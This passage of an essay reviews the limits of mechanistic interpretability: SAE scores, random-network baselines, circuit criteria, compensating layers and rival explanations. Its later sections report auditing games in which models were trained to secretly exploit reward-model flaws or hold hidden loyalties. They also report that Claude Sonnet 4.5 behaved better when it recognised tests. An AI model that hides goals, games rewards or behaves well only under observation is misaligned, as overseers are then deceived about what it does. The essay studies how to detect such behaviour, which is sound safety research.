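| Changing the model's behaviour through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result is more damaging for SAEs than the earlier one. A random transformer has nothing to discover beyond its input, so a good score on one reveals a flaw in the scoring method. In this case the activations came from trained models, which have learned structure, yet learning the directions barely improved the SAEs' performance on these tests.

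Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65%. The two settings differ in many ways, so one can't infer that Sonnet's dictionaries missed nine features in ten. But explaining around 70% of the variance isn't enough to establish that a dictionary has found the right features.

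### Dead salmon

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. This happened because the standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 of them.

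*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper finds several correlations between the model's activations and whether a review is positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicts the reviewer's opinion better than chance.

A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but a probe's success can survive any such correction even if it reflects nothing the model learned in training. Even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, which a probe can learn to tell apart. Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on a trained model and 72% on a random one, where guessing would give 50%. The result on the trained model is 30 points better than guessing, but only 8 of those points could be due to what the model learned.

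### When a circuit counts as an explanation

A circuit makes a stronger claim than a heat map or a feature label, because it names the parts that do the work. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging one, along with the circuit they found in GPT-2 small:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone does the task about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: this stays true when one removes the same parts from both.
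- Minimality: every part of the circuit matters, at least once certain other parts are gone.

A small made-up model shows why faithfulness alone is too weak a test of an explanation. Parts A and B each solve a task on their own and score 4, and the model's score is the higher of the two. Part C is unrelated to the task.

| Proposed circuit | Its score | Its score without A | Model's score without A | Result |
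|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | Faithful, incomplete |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 | Meets all three |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 4 | Not minimal |

The first circuit matches the full model exactly but leaves out half of what the model does. Testing for minimality by removing one part at a time can also mislead. Removing either A or B from the second circuit changes nothing while the other remains, so a researcher would conclude that neither is needed. Removing B has an effect only once A is gone, and removing C never has any effect.

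The circuit in GPT-2 small did well on faithfulness, and each of its heads had an effect of at least 1% of the model's preference for the right name. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled some at random and removed whole groups, such as all the name movers. The circuit and the model stayed close each time. Then they searched for the worst subset, adding one part at a time, and found sets where the two differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original preference of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and made no obvious sense. The differences show that something in the model was doing the task in a way the circuit doesn't describe.

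"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. This circuit's score came within 0.1 of the full model's, while the more complete circuit's was 0.46 away. Ranking the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the worse circuit. Removing components at random quickly showed that the cruder circuit was worse.

### Compensation and dormant paths

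Ablation, which seems like the most direct way to find out whether a part matters, assumes that the rest of the model works as before. This was false in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over when the name mover heads were removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

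In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it prompts that require recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, or how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from a different prompt.

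In most layers the second number was smaller than the first, and the two were only weakly related. One would expect the second to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late neuron layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less.

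Suppose a layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit. When a researcher removes it, a later attention layer adds 1 more than before and a neuron layer subtracts 0.5 less, so the logit falls by only 0.5. A researcher who looks only at this ablation would rate the layer as minor. McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was usually partial, so ablation still detects many important parts but measures their importance poorly. They also note that the later layer may be replacing more than the lost logit, and that only experiments with several ablations at once could settle this.

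Activation patching has the opposite weakness, because it can make an irrelevant part look important. This happens most easily when researchers patch a single direction in an activation. For example, suppose an activation has two entries and the output depends only on the second. On ordinary inputs, the first entry is 1 or −1, depending on some property of the text, and the second is always 0. The activation's component along the direction (1, 1) also varies with the property, because the first entry does. Copying that component from a text with (1, 0) into a run with (−1, 0) produces (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has made the second entry 1, a value it never takes on ordinary inputs.

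The model ignored the property until the experiment activated a path that no ordinary input uses, but the patch makes it look as if the model normally uses this direction to handle the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2023 on illusions of this kind. Checking whether the patched activation resembles any that occur naturally would catch my example, but what counts as natural is much less obvious in a real model, where activations have thousands of entries.

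### Many explanations for one network

Even flawless experiments may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough for them to list the candidates. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

Researchers have tested two ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers, then work out which logical step each neuron carries out. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons whose activations correspond to its intermediate values. For XOR, one algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first. When both inputs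 are true, the first algorithm's intermediate values ("at least one" and "both") are both true, while the second's are both false. The two algorithms are therefore different explanations of what happens inside the network.

Researchers test the second approach with a version of activation patching. They replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input, replace the matching neurons' activations in the network with those from the same input, and check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. A perfect score means they always do.

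Both algorithms got perfect scores, each in several places in the same network. The search from circuits to interpretations also found many circuits that never made a mistake, and several valid interpretations for a single circuit. In all, more than 45,000 explanations passed.

Some of this ambiguity comes from deciding which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "at least one input is true" if the cutoff is 0.5, but "both are true" if it is 1.5. Its activations fit either description, and only the way later neurons use them could favour one.

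Méloux and colleagues' result is an existence proof, so it doesn't tell us how many explanations a typical circuit in a language model has. There might be fewer than for XOR, because XOR has only four possible inputs to separate rival explanations, while a language model has to behave correctly on an enormous number of texts. But a larger model also has far more subsets of components and more redundant paths, which could allow more explanations.

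Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what a network does or help people control it. On that view, two explanations that predict equally well are equally good. But the choice between them can matter when someone uses them outside the tests. For example, if two explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, someone trying to rid a model of a harmful ability would remove different neurons depending on which explanation they used.

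### Better tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism in question. The choice of null model depends on the question. A fully random network shows what the architecture and input produce without training. Randomising one block of layers shows whether that block contributes anything, and a checkpoint from early in training shows whether the finding depends on what the model learned later. A computer can create a scrambled copy of a network in moments, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

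The paper acknowledges that outperforming a random network is a weak test. This test rules out findings that don't depend on training, but it doesn't resolve the problem of rival explanations. For probes and SAEs, the paper recommends accepting a narrower range of explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be. Circuits need more varied interventions, because any single one can miss redundant paths. Stander and colleagues' absolute-value experiment, which distinguished between two explanations of the same logits, was an intervention of this kind.

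Researchers disagree about another remedy, shared benchmarks. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn at Anthropic have argued that the field is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without fixed metrics. In notes to a rap about the field, published on a Stanford page in 2026, Christopher Potts replies that benchmarks give newcomers a way to be heard. He began his career in linguistics, where he saw a research programme go 30 years without getting past the programme stage. Without a common test, he argues, attention goes to groups that are already influential. In his account, negative results about SAEs had little influence until prominent insiders reported them, and then opinion turned too far against SAEs.

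Potts helped create *AxBench*, on which SAEs did badly, so he has a stake in this. But the benchmark's later history supports him. A paper claiming that SAEs can beat the simple baselines after all prompted his song, and that claim was possible because there was a common test. He concedes that Olah and Jermyn are right to worry that people may polish old methods to climb a ranking. Benchmarks of this kind also test for concepts chosen beforehand, while a safety audit has to find problems that nobody has named.

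### Audits with a planted answer

One way to test an audit is to hide something in a model and see which auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, without revealing that goal.

Researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described 52 flaws, including a fondness for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit only some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits.

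Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They used SAEs, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the goal.

The result was encouraging for audits with full access, but less clearly so for interpretability. The winning teams could read the documents that had planted the goal, and an auditor who finds one, such as an essay about reward models that favor chocolate, has little need to study activations. The comparison also involves only four teams. The goal was trained in deliberately, so it may have left clearer traces than one that emerged by accident.

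*AuditBench* (2026) expanded the game to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent does the investigating, which makes it possible to compare many tools. Some tools that gave good evidence when tested alone helped the agent little, because it failed to use them or to draw the right conclusion from their output. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts and did not look inside the model being investigated. The agent found a behaviour much more easily when the researchers had planted it using invented documents than when they had used examples of the behaviour itself. This supports the worry about the original game.

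Prompting had also outperformed activation oracles on one secret-keeping task, so methods that look inside a model need to be compared with questioning it, which takes little effort. These methods are most likely to do better than questioning when a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because questioning alone can't show how it behaves otherwise.

### Audits of deployed models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, reported that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The company's researchers therefore looked for internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations and suppressed them while rerunning the tests.

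In some cases Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often, which suggests that at least part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the tests. Nobody could have established this from the transcripts alone, so the audit needed access to the model's internals.

Suppressing the model's representations of being tested could not show how it behaves when they are entirely absent, because other representations may carry the same information, much as one layer can stand in for another. Suppression can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. As in the dead-salmon argument, a fair comparison requires suppressing unrelated directions of similar strength and checking that this has less effect. Because the researchers had to know what to look for, the method cannot rule out a concern they hadn't thought of.

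### How much reading is needed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He considers it unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and he compares the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He wants interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he describes a race between this research and the models' growing abilities.

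The difficulty is reliability. A scan that finds a problem is useful even if it misses others, but finding nothing is reassuring only if one knows how often the scan misses problems. Researchers can use auditing games to estimate that rate for planted problems, but it is much harder to know whether real problems resemble the planted ones.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistake because neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or an economy, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few parts that a person can follow. They say years of work on it have produced little of practical use, and recommend instead studying how patterns of activation across a whole network correspond to concepts such as honesty.

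A short mechanism may not exist for much of what a model does, and the circuits with hundreds of neurons and 100,000 connections are consistent with this. But a particular failure may still have a short explanation, just as meteorologists can explain a particular storm without being able to state the weather in a sentence. The alternative, looking for patterns that correlate with traits such as honesty, requires the same controls and interventions as any other method, because a pattern that correlates with honesty on the examples a researcher chose may correlate with something else on others.

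In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering, partly because of their disappointing experience with SAEs. They still look inside models, but they now start from a concrete safety problem, choose a task where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. This makes it hard for a team to fool itself for long, because it can compare methods by how much they help on the task.

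The weakness of this approach is that someone must first identify the tasks. A team that measures itself only on problems it can already state may neglect the slower work of exploring what is in a model. Researchers found the "toxic persona" feature through such exploration. Nanda and his colleagues accept that exploration has a place, so the dispute is largely about how long it should continue without a measurable result.

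Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that anyone will ever fully understand a neural network. In an October 2024 talk reported by Xataka, he said there were fundamental reasons for this, although research might still turn up interesting clues. He has more hope for building AI whose process for reaching an answer breaks down into parts people can interpret.

Such a system could be easier to check even if each part remained opaque, just as one can check a long calculation line by line without knowing how the person worked out each line. But the steps shown have to be the ones that produce the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition did not match the steps it used, so a readable decomposition still needs checks of what happens inside the model. Bengio's doubt predates the 2026 work on neurons, and the most optimistic reading of that work contradicts him. The work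 has so far produced descriptions of individual neurons, and the disagreement with Bengio is about whether such descriptions will ever add up to an account of the whole model.
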